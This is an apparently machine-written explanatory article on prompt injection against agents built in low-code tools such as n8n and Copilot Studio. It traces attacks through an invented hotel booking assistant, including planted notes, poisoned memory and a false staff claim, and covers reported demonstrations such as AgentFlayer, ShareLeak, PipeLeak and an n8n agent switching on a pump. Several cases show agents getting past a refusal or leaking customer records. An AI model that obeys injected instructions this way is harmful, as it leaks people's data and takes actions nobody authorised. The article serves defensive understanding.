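# Prompt injection in low-code agent workflows and controls on sensitive actions

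## What a chat-triggered agent workflow consists of

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the system's builder or user. In a chatbot that only produces text, the damage is mostly limited to a bad answer. The damage goes further when the model can also read and edit customer records and send email. Low-code platforms have made it easy to give a model this access.

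A low-code workflow is an automation built by connecting ready-made blocks on a canvas, with little or no programming. n8n, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Langflow and Flowise all work this way. *Review of Tools for Zero-Code LLM Based Application Development* (Pattnayak and Bohra, 2025) uses the industry term "citizen developers" for staff who build and deploy applications on such platforms without traditional coding, and often without any security training.

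Each block in a workflow is a node. Some nodes start the workflow, some fetch or send data, and some decide where the data goes next. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a typical n8n workflow that uses a language model. The workflow checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes. A model sorts each new message into a category such as high priority, inquiry or billing, a separate prompt for each category produces a reply, and the workflow saves that reply as a draft. The builder chose every step and its order, and the model can only supply the category label and the text of the reply.

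In an agent workflow, the model's output determines which step runs next. Tang and his co-authors classified 6,003 public n8n workflows and found that planning or agentic execution was the main task in 999 of them, so this design is common, though far from the only one.

### A booking assistant

The example used throughout is an invented small hotel that wants to let guests ask about and change their reservations through a chat window on its website. A front-desk employee builds the assistant in n8n.

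The workflow begins with a chat trigger, a node that runs the workflow each time someone sends a chat message. A conversation of ten messages therefore runs the workflow ten times, as n8n's *Chat Trigger* warns customers whose plans limit the number of runs. The builder can make the chat public and choose no authentication, one username and password that everybody shares, or a login with an n8n account. Hotel guests have no n8n accounts, so the front desk picks "None", and anyone who finds the page can then write to the assistant.

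The trigger passes each message to an agent node, where a language model decides, in a loop, which tools to call and with what inputs. (According to n8n's *Key concept glossary*, n8n now also uses "agent" for a separate product, still in preview, that sits outside workflows. Here the word always means the node.) The builder attaches this chat model to the node, choosing from suppliers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The builder can also write a system message, a fixed text sent to the model before the conversation. The hotel's system message contains instructions to help guests with their own bookings and to keep other guests' details private, a rule that exists nowhere else in the workflow.

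Memory is stored conversation, or notes, that the workflow puts back into the model's input on later turns. Without it, the model would receive each message without the earlier ones. The hotel uses the easiest option, n8n's *Simple Memory*. Its two settings are the key under which to store the conversation and the number of past exchanges to put back. Other memory nodes keep the history in a database such as Redis or Postgres. n8n's documentation is a little inconsistent about how long memory lasts. According to n8n's *Tools Agent*, memory doesn't persist between sessions, yet the chat trigger has an option to load messages from a previous session. The hotel leaves that option off, so its assistant has memory of the current session only.

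A tool is an operation the agent may call, such as reading a table or sending an email, and a tool call is one use of it. n8n requires at least one tool on every agent node and offers more than a hundred, among them Gmail, Postgres, the payment service Stripe and the administration console of Google Workspace. n8n's *How tools work* singles out three as especially powerful: one runs any other n8n workflow, one runs code, and one sends requests to web addresses. The hotel needs nothing so broad and attaches three tools of its own:

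- "Look up booking" takes any booking number and returns the whole record.
- "Update booking" can write any field of a record.
- "Send email" takes any recipient, subject and text.

Each booking also has a notes field, which guests fill in when they reserve. They mention late arrivals, allergies, a cot for the baby.

The last kind of component is the condition. If and Switch nodes split a workflow into branches. In n8n's example, urgent bug reports take one branch and ordinary reports take another. A condition can test a form field, a label that a model produced, or the result of a screening block such as n8n's Guardrails node. The booking assistant starts with no conditions.

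### One turn of the chat

Suppose a guest asks to move booking 4471 from Thursday to Friday and to have a confirmation by email.

1. The chat trigger receives the message, starts a run of the workflow and hands the text to the agent node in a field named `chatInput`.
2. The agent node assembles the model's input: the system message, the recent exchanges from memory, a description of each tool with the inputs it accepts, and the new message.
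3. The model returns a request to call "look up booking" with the number 4471. The model has no connection of its own to the booking database. The agent node takes the request and runs the tool.
4. The tool returns the record, and the agent node adds all of it to the model's input, the guest's notes included.
5. The model runs again on this longer input and requests "update booking" with the new date. After that result comes back, the model runs a third time and requests "send email".
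6. On its fourth run the model returns ordinary text with no tool request in it. The loop ends, the exchange goes into memory, and the text goes back to the guest as the reply.

n8n's *What agents do* describes the same pattern on a smaller scale, with one run to call a tool and another to evaluate the tool's response and answer the user. The number of runs is capped at ten by default, and the builder can change this limit. One chat message can therefore trigger several tool calls before any reply appears. In this example, the guest sent one sentence, and the workflow changed the hotel's database and sent an email outside the hotel. By default, the guest sees only the final text, not the steps that led to it.

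### The main path and the tool links

An n8n canvas has two kinds of line. The main connections pass data from node to node, and the other lines attach the chat model, memory and tools to the agent node. n8n calls these attached parts sub-nodes, and its *Sub-nodes* describes them as configuring the group they belong to. Tang and colleagues had to separate the two kinds of line before they could analyse their workflows, because the main connections describe the order of execution while the others describe how the builder has set up the AI components.

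The booking assistant's main path runs from the chat trigger to the agent node and ends there. The three tools connect to the agent node through tool links.

This limits where a check can go. An If node between the trigger and the agent receives the guest's message, and one after the agent receives the final reply. Neither receives the booking record from step 4 or the email address from step 5, because that data travels over the tool links while the agent node is still running. The email has already been sent by the time the second If node runs. If streaming is switched on in both the trigger and the agent node, the reply also appears in the guest's chat window as the model generates it, so a later node can hold back little of it.

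A builder can work around this in n8n by making a tool a complete workflow, with its own main path and conditions, or by putting a human review step on the link between the agent and a tool. Both take deliberate effort. Someone who reads the canvas from left to right and adds a condition where there seems to be room for one will check the message or the reply, but none of the tool calls.

### What the model fills in, and whose account it uses

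Every tool has input fields, such as the recipient, subject and body in "Send email". For each field, the builder can enter a fixed value, use a formula that takes a value from elsewhere in the workflow, or let the model fill it in.

n8n's *Use AI for parameters* describes a button at the end of each suitable field. When the button is active, the model supplies the field's value on every call. Builders who want more control can write the underlying function, `$fromAI()`, themselves. It requires a name for the value and accepts an optional description, data type and default. A field can also be partly fixed. In n8n's example, every subject line begins with "Generated by AI:" and the model supplies the rest.

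n8n explains that the name and description are only hints and don't refer to an existing value. If the builder names the value `email`, the model looks for an email address in its context, in other tools and in the input data, and in a chat it may ask the user for one. The booking assistant's context includes the notes field, so the model could choose an address that a stranger typed there instead of the one in the guest's contact details. The data type doesn't prevent this, because any address is a valid string.

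The hotel's builder clicked the button on every field of every tool, so "look up booking" accepts any number and "send email" accepts any recipient. The builder did this because it was the quickest way to get the assistant working, not because anyone had decided that the assistant should be able to email anyone.

A tool also needs permission to access the system it works on. n8n stores this as a credential, which is a saved password, key or authorisation for an outside service. The default is a fixed credential, so the workflow uses the same account whoever triggers it. n8n's *End-user credentials* warns that a shared account "can expose one person's access and data to everyone else". To answer an anonymous visitor's question, the hotel's workflow searches the database with the hotel's own login, which can open every booking, and it sends the confirmation from the hotel's own mailbox.

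n8n has an alternative in which each user connects a personal account and the workflow runs with that account's access. It is a preview feature for Enterprise customers, and n8n advises against relying on it in production. It covers only services that use the OAuth sign-in standard, and only three ways of starting a workflow: by hand, through n8n's Chat Hub, or through a trigger for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI programs to tools. A hotel guest on a public web page fits none of these.

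Even personal accounts would close only part of the gap. Security researchers at Microsoft describe a constructed but realistic scenario in which an agent opens SharePoint documents with the identity of the signed-in user. A malicious insider adds instructions to a document they are allowed to edit. When the agent processes that document, it follows the instructions and uses the signed-in user's access rights to read a confidential file that the insider could not open.

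### The same parts on other platforms

In Copilot Studio, the generative orchestrator has the role of the agent node. For each message or event, it builds a plan from topics (conversation flows that the builder lays out step by step), tools and knowledge sources. An event can be an email arriving in a mailbox, so an agent can start work without anyone opening a chat. Flowise is closer to n8n, in that the builder connects nodes for models, tools and data on a canvas. The table follows n8n's and Microsoft's own descriptions and, for Flowise, Pattnayak and Bohra's 2025 survey.

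| Role | n8n | Copilot Studio | Flowise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides the next step | AI Agent node | Generative orchestrator | Agent modules |
| Acts on other systems | Tool sub-nodes | Tools, such as connector actions | Tool nodes, including custom tools |
| Applies the builder's fixed logic | If and Switch nodes | Conditions inside topics | Decision nodes, branches and loops |
| Supplies stored text to the model | Memory sub-nodes, vector stores | Knowledge sources | Memory nodes, vector databases |

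Pattnayak and Bohra group Langflow with Flowise as platforms that took their design from programmers' AI frameworks and give the builder explicit control over branching. Simpler no-code products tend to leave the branching to the model.

### Injection and sensitive actions

Attackers can reach the model in two ways. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. For example, a visitor to the hotel's page might claim to be the night manager and ask for the details of someone else's booking. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in data that the agent reads. For example, the attacker might reserve a room and use the notes field to ask the model to email other guests' details to an outside address. When someone, such as a receptionist, later asks the assistant about that booking, "look up booking" returns the record, and the attacker's request enters the model's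 input as part of an ordinary tool result.

A model may act on a request in a notes field because it receives the system message, the memory, the guest's message and the tool results as one long sequence of text. Programmers met a similar problem with databases when attackers typed commands into web forms. They dependably solved it by having the program send the command and the user's values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. Language models have no such separation. Labels in the text mark which part came from whom, and developers train models to give the builder's part more weight. Models learn this tendency from examples, and it often holds, but no mechanism guarantees that it will hold for the next input. The labels are also only as reliable as the workflow that attaches them. n8n's *How memory works* mentions a node that can insert messages that look as though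 the user sent them, to give the model more context.

The booking assistant's problem is only partly technical. Guests often put requests in the notes field, and the hotel wants the assistant to consider them. "Please send the confirmation to my sister as well" is an instruction that sits in data, and acting on it may be good service. To tell it apart from the attacker's note, the model has to judge from the text alone who wrote the note and what that person may ask for.

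The harm from a wrong judgement depends on the tool call that follows. A sensitive action is a tool call that discloses protected data, changes a record, spends money or sends something outside the organisation. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* lists sending messages, modifying records and deleting data as examples of higher-risk tools, which would cover "send email" and "update booking". "Look up booking" can also be sensitive, though it is easy to overlook because it only reads data. The hotel's assistant has no login, so a lookup can show a guest's name, dates and contact details to anyone who supplies the right number.

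## How injected text reaches a sensitive action

Two terms from software security help trace an attack through a workflow. A source is a place where text that an attacker may have written enters the system, and a sink is an operation that can do harm if that text influences it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to agents. It defines a source as any tool whose result may contain an attacker's text, such as a web search, and a sink as any tool whose use may affect security, such as sending email. In the hotel's booking assistant, the chat message is also a source. "Look up booking" is both a source and a sink, because it returns notes that strangers wrote and discloses guests' details.

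### A chat message that asks for other guests' bookings

An attacker opens the hotel's public page, claims to be the night manager and asks who is staying under booking 4472. The chat trigger passes the text to the agent node. The model's input now contains the system message, which includes a rule to keep other guests' details private, followed by the attacker's claim to be an exception to that rule. If the model accepts the claim, it requests "look up booking" with the number 4472. The agent node runs the tool and calls the model again with the record, and the model writes the guest's name, dates and contact details into the reply.

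The source here is the chat message and the sink is "look up booking". If the hotel numbers its bookings in order, the attacker can ask for 4473 and 4474 next, or for several bookings in one message. If the model refuses, the attacker can reword the request and try again.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, written for users of its visual workflow tool, gives much the same example, in which a prompt tricks a data lookup agent into sending raw customer records instead of a summary. OpenAI adds that a model can leak private data even without an attacker. At the hotel, a guest who mistypes a booking number could receive a stranger's record.

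### Instructions in a booking's notes field

The second attack starts outside the chat.

1. The attacker reserves a room through the hotel's ordinary booking form. In the notes field they write a request, addressed to the assistant, to email the details of the next few bookings to an outside address. The database stores this as part of booking 4480. The workflow has not run yet.
2. Two days later a receptionist asks the assistant when the guest in booking 4480 arrives. The message is harmless, and a check on it would rightly let it through.
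3. The model requests "look up booking" with 4480. The tool returns the whole record, and the agent node adds it to the model's input.
4. If the model treats the note as an instruction, it looks up bookings 4481 and 4482 and then requests "send email", with those records as the text and the attacker's address as the recipient.
5. On its last run the model answers the receptionist's question: the guest arrives at nine in the evening.

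This time the source is the result of the first lookup and the sink is "send email". The attacker never opened the chat, so a login on the chat page would have made no difference. (Two security companies, Tenable and Zenity, have carried out attacks on agents built in Copilot Studio.)

The builder could block this route by having the lookup tool return the dates and the room but not the notes. OpenAI's similar but more general advice is to take only specific fields from outside text, such as a choice from a fixed list. A booking form with only tick boxes for "late arrival" and "cot" would prevent an attacker from writing a sentence, but it would also prevent a guest from describing an allergy. OpenAI says that such measures greatly reduce the risk but don't remove it.

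### Why the tool carries out the request

When "look up booking" runs, n8n sends the database a query under the hotel's saved login. The database checks that the login is valid and may read bookings, then returns the record. The query contains a booking number but nothing about the person in the chat. Because every query comes from the same account, the database could not enforce a rule that guests may see only their own bookings. The mail server likewise has no way to identify the person in the chat when it receives a message from the hotel's own mailbox.

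Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program that has its own authority and acts on requests from others. It is confused when someone with less authority gets it to use its authority for them. The attacker has no rights in the hotel's booking system and doesn't need any, because the workflow already has them.

Stricter access to the chat gives only limited protection. Besides the login with an n8n account, n8n has a setting that requires each user to have permission to run the workflow. Both settings control who may start a run, but they don't limit which bookings the run may open.

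Giving each user a personal connection limits the tool further, because it then runs with the rights of the person in the chat. This would stop the false night manager, whose own account could open at most one booking, but not the note in booking 4480. There, the person in the chat is a receptionist whose account can legitimately open every booking, so the attacker's text uses her rights instead of the hotel's. Microsoft's SharePoint scenario has the same structure.

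For a public chat, the builder needs to get the guest's identity to the tool without letting the model supply it. n8n's *Common issues* page for the chat trigger describes how the website can pass extra data along with the chat, such as a user ID from a cookie, for later nodes to read. A builder could put that ID into a fixed field of the lookup tool. But a visitor can change what their browser sends, so the workflow would first have to verify the ID against the hotel's own login system.

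### A condition placed after the agent node

A builder who worries about leaks may add an If node after the agent node to send suspicious results to a member of staff. In the attack through the notes field, the If node runs after step 5, when the agent node has already run three lookups and sent the email.

The If node also has very little to check, because in a basic workflow n8n's agent node passes on only its final text, in a field named `output` or `text`. Here that text is one true, harmless sentence about a guest who arrives at nine. A better classifier would not help, since the sentence does not mention the email. The builder might ask the agent to add a field recording whether it did anything sensitive, and branch on that. But the same model would fill in the field with the attacker's note still in its input, so the note could influence that answer too.

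A late check can still help. The false night manager gets the data through the reply, so a condition that withholds the reply can prevent that disclosure if streaming is off. Staff can also reverse a wrong date change if an alert reaches them in time, but they can't recall an email.

To check a condition before sending an email, the builder has to move the email step out of the agent and onto the main path of the workflow. The agent loses its "send email" tool and returns only a booking number and the type of message to send. An If node checks those two values, and an email node after it looks up the guest's address and sends a standard message. The hotel loses some flexibility because the assistant can no longer choose any recipient or write its own emails.

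### Instructions saved to memory

Both attacks described so far finish within one run of the workflow. Memory can carry injected text into later runs, and sometimes into other people's conversations. How far the text spreads depends on how the platform decides whose memory to load.

n8n's memory nodes store each conversation under a session key and load whatever the workflow has stored under the same key. n8n's *Common issues* page for the Simple Memory node explains that the node usually takes this key, the session ID, from the chat trigger. A builder who starts the workflow some other way has to supply one.

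The chat trigger in turn gets the ID from the visitor's browser. n8n's instructions for its embeddable chat window include a setting for the name under which the window sends the session ID. A forum question, *How to use N8N Chat LoadPreviousSession set as Manually?*, reproduces a real request from the window that contains a long, random-looking ID. In another thread, *Persistent Chat Session*, a user reports finding the ID in the browser's storage. In a chat without a login, then, the ID separates one visitor's conversation from another's. An ID that long is hard to guess, so with the default setup a stranger is unlikely to end up in someone else's conversation.

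Flowise works similarly. According to Flowise, its chat window generates a new session ID for each new interaction, but programs that call the workflow directly can supply their own.

A poorly chosen session key creates the problem. A reply to Mohammad_Shahid in *What is the meaning of session id in simple memory* suggests using something unique to each user, such as a phone number. That is reasonable if a messaging service supplies the number, but a bad idea if visitors type it into a web page, because anyone can enter someone else's. A fixed key is worse. n8n accepts one such as `my_test_session` for testing, but tells builders to set up proper session management before they publish.

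If two people share a key, each one's messages go into the model's input during the other's conversation. vitorsj (2025), a builder on n8n's forum, could only find a way to set a fixed ID for a Postgres memory and reported that this merged different users into one conversation. sathish88, in *User Data Leak Across Concurrent Sessions in Chatbot Flow (Session Isolation Failing)*, described a chatbot that showed one user an email address or phone number that another had entered. The cause of that leak is unclear, and a respondent had seen no other reports of it. These two posts don't show how common such mistakes are.

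Now suppose that the hotel has switched to Postgres memory and that the builder has left the test key in place.

On Monday the attacker writes in the public chat, as if stating a house rule, that a copy of every confirmation must go to a second address. The model's reply accepts the instruction but calls no tool, and the workflow stores the exchange. On Tuesday a guest asks to move her booking and receive a confirmation. The memory node adds Monday's exchange to the model's input, where it looks like an earlier user request that the assistant accepted. The model changes the date and emails the confirmation to both the guest and the attacker.

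On Tuesday the source is the memory node, which loads the rule from Monday's chat message, and the sink is "send email". Screening Tuesday's message and booking record would find nothing. The memory node loads only a set number of past exchanges, so on a busy chat the rule would soon drop out unless the attacker repeated it.

A separate random ID for each visitor prevents this version of the attack. The software must still check permissions, as a different flaw in n8n shows. According to GitLab's advisory database, anyone who knew the ID of a workflow run could join its public chat while the workflow was waiting for input, receive the prompt meant for the real user, and answer in that user's place. NVD's *CVE-2026-42228* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, classifies it as missing authorization.

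### Unit 42's test of a separate memory for each user

If an attacker can get the victim's own session to store the attacker's text, the two don't need to share a key. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents on Amazon's cloud. The team built a travel assistant that could book, retrieve and cancel trips and read web pages. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts, and each user had an isolated memory. The team did not turn on Guardrails, Bedrock's filter for attacks and unwanted content.

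Bedrock's memory works differently from n8n's. When a session ends, a model summarises its text, which includes the results of tool calls and therefore any web page the agent has read. The default summary covers the user's goals and the assistant's actions, and the summarisation prompt includes an instruction never to forget any detail. The service stores the summary for up to 365 days and adds it to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

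In the test scenario, the attacker persuaded the victim to give the assistant a link to a page containing hidden text. The text was laid out so that the summarising model would mistake part of it for its own instructions. It was aimed only at the summary, so the assistant answered normally during that first session. When the session ended, the model wrote the attacker's instructions into the summary under an invented topic, "validation goal", and the service saved them with everything else.

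The victim returned several days later to book another trip. The assistant completed the booking, but its plan also included the attacker's steps. It put the booking information into a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address, which sent the attacker the data. The sink was the tool for reading web pages. A builder checking for dangerous tools might well have overlooked it, because it appears only to fetch information.

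Isolated memory limited the damage to one user, but it didn't protect her, because the poisoned summary came from her own session. Bedrock's default prompt made things worse by putting that summary of untrusted text in the developer's instructions. OpenAI advises builders to keep untrusted text out of those instructions, since models give them more weight than anything else. An n8n builder can make the same mistake by writing a formula that inserts stored notes into the system message.

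Amazon told Unit 42 that the problem is easy to mitigate and that Guardrails with the prompt-attack policy provides effective protection. Unit 42 accepts that Bedrock's built-in protections can mitigate this particular attack, but it reports no test with them switched on and no success rate over repeated attempts. The test therefore shows that the attack can work on a minimally protected agent, but not how often it would work on a well-configured one. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells products that the article recommends as defences.

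A check just before the workflow writes to memory could interrupt this route. In *Feature Request*, Vaishnavi_Gudur asked for such a check on n8n's forum. Another member replied that n8n already has general building blocks, such as its Guardrails node and human review, but its documentation doesn't appear to describe a scan before memory writes.

The table lists where a control could go on each of the three routes through the booking assistant. Logging can record every tool call on all three.

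| Point on the route | False night manager in the chat | Instructions in a booking note | House rule saved to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text enters | Login on the chat; screening of the message | Fixed choices in the booking form | Screening of Monday's message; screening before the exchange goes into memory |
| Before the model reads it | Same as above | Lookup that leaves out the notes; screening of the tool's result | Separate key for each visitor; expiry of old exchanges; screening of what memory returns |
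| Between the model's request and the tool | Check that the guest owns the booking; approval by staff | Recipient fixed to the address on the booking; approval by staff | Recipient fixed to the address on the booking; approval by staff |
| After the agent node | Holding back the reply | Alert only | Alert only |

### Why untrusted text is hard to follow through an agent

In an ordinary program, a security tool can follow untrusted text by taint tracking. It marks a value that comes from outside, copies the mark whenever the program copies or combines the value, and raises an alarm if a marked value reaches a dangerous operation. This works because the tool can identify exactly which earlier values went into each new one. But when a language model fills in a tool call, any part of its input may have influenced the call, and no record shows which parts did.

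A simple tracker could mark everything the model produces once it has read untrusted text. At the hotel every lookup returns a notes field, so nearly every confirmation email would set off the alarm. The tracker could instead search each tool call for the attacker's words, but then it would miss a good deal. Cai and colleagues describe what it would miss:

- **Rewording.** In one of their test cases, a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report but to rewrite it in polished language. The patient's diagnosis reaches the report without a single sentence of the original.
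- **Influence on a choice.** The attacker's text may decide which tool the agent calls and appear nowhere in the call. A booking note could ask the assistant to send a confirmation whenever it looks up a record. The email would then contain only ordinary booking details and go to the right guest, yet without the note the assistant would not have sent it.
- **Delay.** The agent stores the text in one session and uses it days later, when a tracker that follows a single run has long since discarded its marks.

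NeuroTaint analyses the log of a run after it has finished. It labels the content from each source and stores the label with anything saved to memory, so the label is still attached when a later session retrieves the text. At each sink, it searches the inputs of the tool call for the source's content, first by exact markers and overlapping wording, then by similarity of meaning. If it finds nothing, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had returned something neutral. It treats a "no" as evidence that the source influenced the call, though this depends on how well one model can judge what another would have done.

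Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own across 20 agent frameworks. The source influenced the sink in half of the scenarios. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, an earlier system that relies mainly on labels for sources and sinks and on the path between them. Of the flows NeuroTaint reported, 92.1% were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. The figures for FIDES were 50.5% and 54.0%. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

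| Type of scenario | Number | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | found 35 | found 31 |
| Influence on a choice only | 40 | found 37 | found 17 |
| Text carried across sessions or agents | 30 | found 28 | found 5 |
| Source and sink present, no influence | 140 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
| Several sources or similar topic, no influence | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |

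The 94 false alarms show the effect of treating any path from source to sink as suspicious. NeuroTaint largely avoids this problem, but it was wrong in all 14 cases where the output merely resembled the source text. Such resemblances would be common at a hotel, where every note and email is about rooms and dates.

The comparison may also overstate NeuroTaint's advantage somewhat, because its developers designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow it was built to detect. FIDES raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, so part of the gap may come from a poor fit with particular frameworks. On two existing benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of flows, the two systems scored almost the same. None of the 20 frameworks is a low-code platform like n8n.

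The main test used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to run the agents. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran them instead, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found dropped to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stop some attacks before any sensitive tool call, which would leave fewer flows to find. The lower figure therefore reflects both attacks that never happened and attacks that NeuroTaint missed.

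NeuroTaint needs a full log of tool calls, memory operations and the model's intermediate reasoning. With that log, it could help the hotel work out which booking note led to which email, but it could not have stopped the email because it only analyses finished runs.

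## Attacks demonstrated on low-code agents

Since 2025, security researchers have used direct and indirect prompt injection against agents built with low-code tools. Every case in the table is a researcher's demonstration, not a real attack. The sixth agent has no named platform, but it has the same parts as a low-code agent.

| Agent | Where the attacker could write | What did the harm | Result | Change afterwards |
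|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agent, Copilot Studio | Chat | Record lookup and update | Three invented customers' card details in a reply; a trip for $0 | None reported |
| Customer-service agent, Copilot Studio | Email inbox | Customer lookup and email | Dozens of test records sent out | Microsoft fix, apparently a filter |
| Form-processing agent, Copilot Studio | Comments field of a form | List lookup and email | Customer data sent out | Microsoft patch, details unpublished |
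| Sales agent, Salesforce Agentforce | Public enquiry form | Lookup of sales enquiries and email | Enquiries sent out in bulk | No public advisory by April 2026 |
| Web-reading agent, n8n | Web page | Control of a simulated machine | Pump switched on | None reported |
| Support agent, platform not named | Support ticket | Database and comment tools | Login tokens published; email addresses encrypted | Docker Hub no longer offers a flawed connector |
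| CSV Agent, Flowise | Chat | Program written by the model | Attacker's code runs on the server | Fix in version 3.1.3 |

### Card details and a free trip

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel agent similar to the hotel's booking assistant. Tenable built the agent in Copilot Studio and filled its SharePoint data with made-up names and card numbers. Customers could use the chat to book a trip or to summarize or change a booking. Tenable gave the agent restrictive instructions and SharePoint actions to create a record, fetch one by its reservation number and update one.

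The researchers interacted with the agent only through the chat. When they asked which tools the agent had, it refused to answer. They then reworded the question to look like part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent listed all its actions with a description of each.

They then asked the agent for reservations 23 to 25. Tenable had chosen an action called "get item" over one called "get items" so that a customer could see only one booking at a time. But that limit applied only to each individual tool call, and the agent called "get item" repeatedly and put all three customers' card details into one message.

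Customers needed the agent's update action to change their dates or the number of guests, but the action could also write to the price field. One more prompt got the agent to change the trip's price from $1,000 to $0.

The first result only loosely qualifies as prompt injection. Tenable says the lookup needed "no tricks, no hacks". Anyone who entered three reservation numbers could have received three records, because the tool did not check whether a reservation belonged to the person asking. The agent's instructions were the only barrier. An update tool without access to the price field would have prevented the free trip, whatever the model did.

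Tenable doesn't name the model or say how many attempts failed. It also doesn't mention a response from Microsoft, and it isn't obvious what Microsoft should have fixed, since Tenable chose the tools and their permissions. Tenable sells a product for securing AI systems and advertises it at the end of the article. Still, the test is simple enough for anyone with Copilot Studio to repeat.

### Customer records sent to a stranger

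If an agent starts whenever an email arrives, an attacker can reach it by email, without a chat window. *AgentFlayer*, by Zenity's research team Zenity Labs, describes an attack on such an agent. The consultancy McKinsey had built a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft presented it on YouTube as an example of what the platform can do. Zenity Labs built a simplified copy of that agent.

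The copy read incoming emails, looked up missing customer details and forwarded each request to the right member of staff. It had a small file of account owners and a connection to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the connection was to a Salesforce sandbox, a test environment.

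Any email to the inbox started the agent, so Zenity Labs attacked it by writing to it:

1. The first stage was reconnaissance. The agent revealed its tools and emailed the attacker the names of its knowledge sources.
2. The attacker then asked for the contents of the account-owner file by name. The agent emailed back the whole file, about ten rows.
3. Finally, the attacker told the agent how to use its Salesforce tool and where to send the results. The agent sent dozens of complete customer records, as many as fitted into one email.

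The attacker's email both started the run and supplied the instructions, so nobody at the company had to read a message or click on anything. By contrast, the note in booking 4480 has no effect until a receptionist asks about it.

Zenity Labs reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft acknowledged the report a week later, confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. Zenity verified the next day that its attack no longer worked. Microsoft classed the flaw as critical and paid Zenity $8,000 on 28 April.

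Microsoft didn't explain the fix. Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that it was mainly a classifier that blocks injected text before it reaches the agent. Zenity argues that such a filter can't be complete, because an attacker can phrase the same request in too many ways. That is plausible, but the article contains no second attack that gets past the filter.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, written for administrators of Microsoft's office software, is more sceptical. Its author instinctively distrusts security researchers' reports, having seen too many overhyped to make a company look good, but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. The author agrees with Zenity Labs that the fix covers only the attack Zenity reported, but thinks stopping staff from building agents would be an overreaction.

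On a page advertising its protection for Copilot Studio, Zenity calls the customer-service agent it showed at the Black Hat security conference "misconfigured", with privileged permissions and access for untrusted users. The test shows what a stranger can do to an agent that accepts email from anyone, can search the customer database and can reply to an outside address, but not how many companies run such an agent. Zenity Labs attacked only its own copy of McKinsey's agent, though it says the original also accepted email from anyone.

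### Instructions in a public form

In April 2026 the start-up Capsule Security published ShareLeak, an attack that uses a SharePoint form field much like the hotel's notes field. It targets a Copilot Studio agent that processes form submissions. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the attacker wrote instructions in an ordinary field, such as "comments". Copilot Studio joined this text to the agent's own instructions, and the model treated it as if the builder had written it. The agent then searched the connected SharePoint lists for customers' names, addresses and phone numbers and emailed them to the attacker.

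Two existing protections failed to stop the attack. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the email still went out. The company's data loss prevention, software meant to stop confidential information from leaving, did not trigger because the agent used a legitimate Outlook action.

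Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, with no action needed from customers. Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-21520 and gave it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The leak happened in Capsule's own testing, and VentureBeat's article describes none after the patch, though its headline could suggest that the patch failed.

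VentureBeat advises companies to check the period between Capsule's discovery and the patch for signs of an attack. Starting earlier would be sensible, since the agents were presumably vulnerable before Capsule found the flaw.

Capsule found a similar problem in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, and named it PipeLeak. The attacker writes instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asks the agent to review that enquiry, the agent follows the instructions, retrieves other people's enquiries and emails them out. Capsule says it found no limit on the number of records that could be leaked and that the employee saw no sign of the leak.

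Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the exfiltration route "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional human approval step. It had not published an advisory about PipeLeak by the time VentureBeat's article appeared.

Blocking one route for stealing data can leave others open, as an earlier Agentforce fix shows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports on ForcedLeak, which Noma Security found and which also began with text in a web enquiry form. Salesforce responded by limiting agents to trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have used. According to Capsule, PipeLeak gets around these measures by emailing the data.

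Capsule has a commercial interest in these attacks because it sells software that checks an agent's tool calls. It launched publicly, with $7 million in funding, on the day it published both attacks. Microsoft's patch is good independent support for ShareLeak, but the only such support for PipeLeak is Salesforce's partial acknowledgement.

### Harm beyond leaked records

Most of these demonstrations end with data being sent by email. Two others involve agents whose tools can control a machine or rewrite a database.

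In *Prompt Injection 101 with n8n*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet connected an n8n agent to a mock-up of an industrial control system, the kind of software that operates pumps and valves. One tool fetched any web page the model chose, and the other could read and change settings in the mock-up. The system message told the model to prefer safe, read-only commands unless someone explicitly asked for more. The control tool's description included a warning that it operated real equipment.

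The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the page contained hidden text, invisible to human visitors, with an instruction to switch on a pump. When the instruction was stated plainly, the model GLM-4.6 told the user about it and asked whether to go ahead. When a longer text presented switching on the pump as a step towards completing the summary, the agent did it. According to veganmosfet, this version worked on GPT-4o and most open-source models, and a more elaborate one worked on GPT-5.

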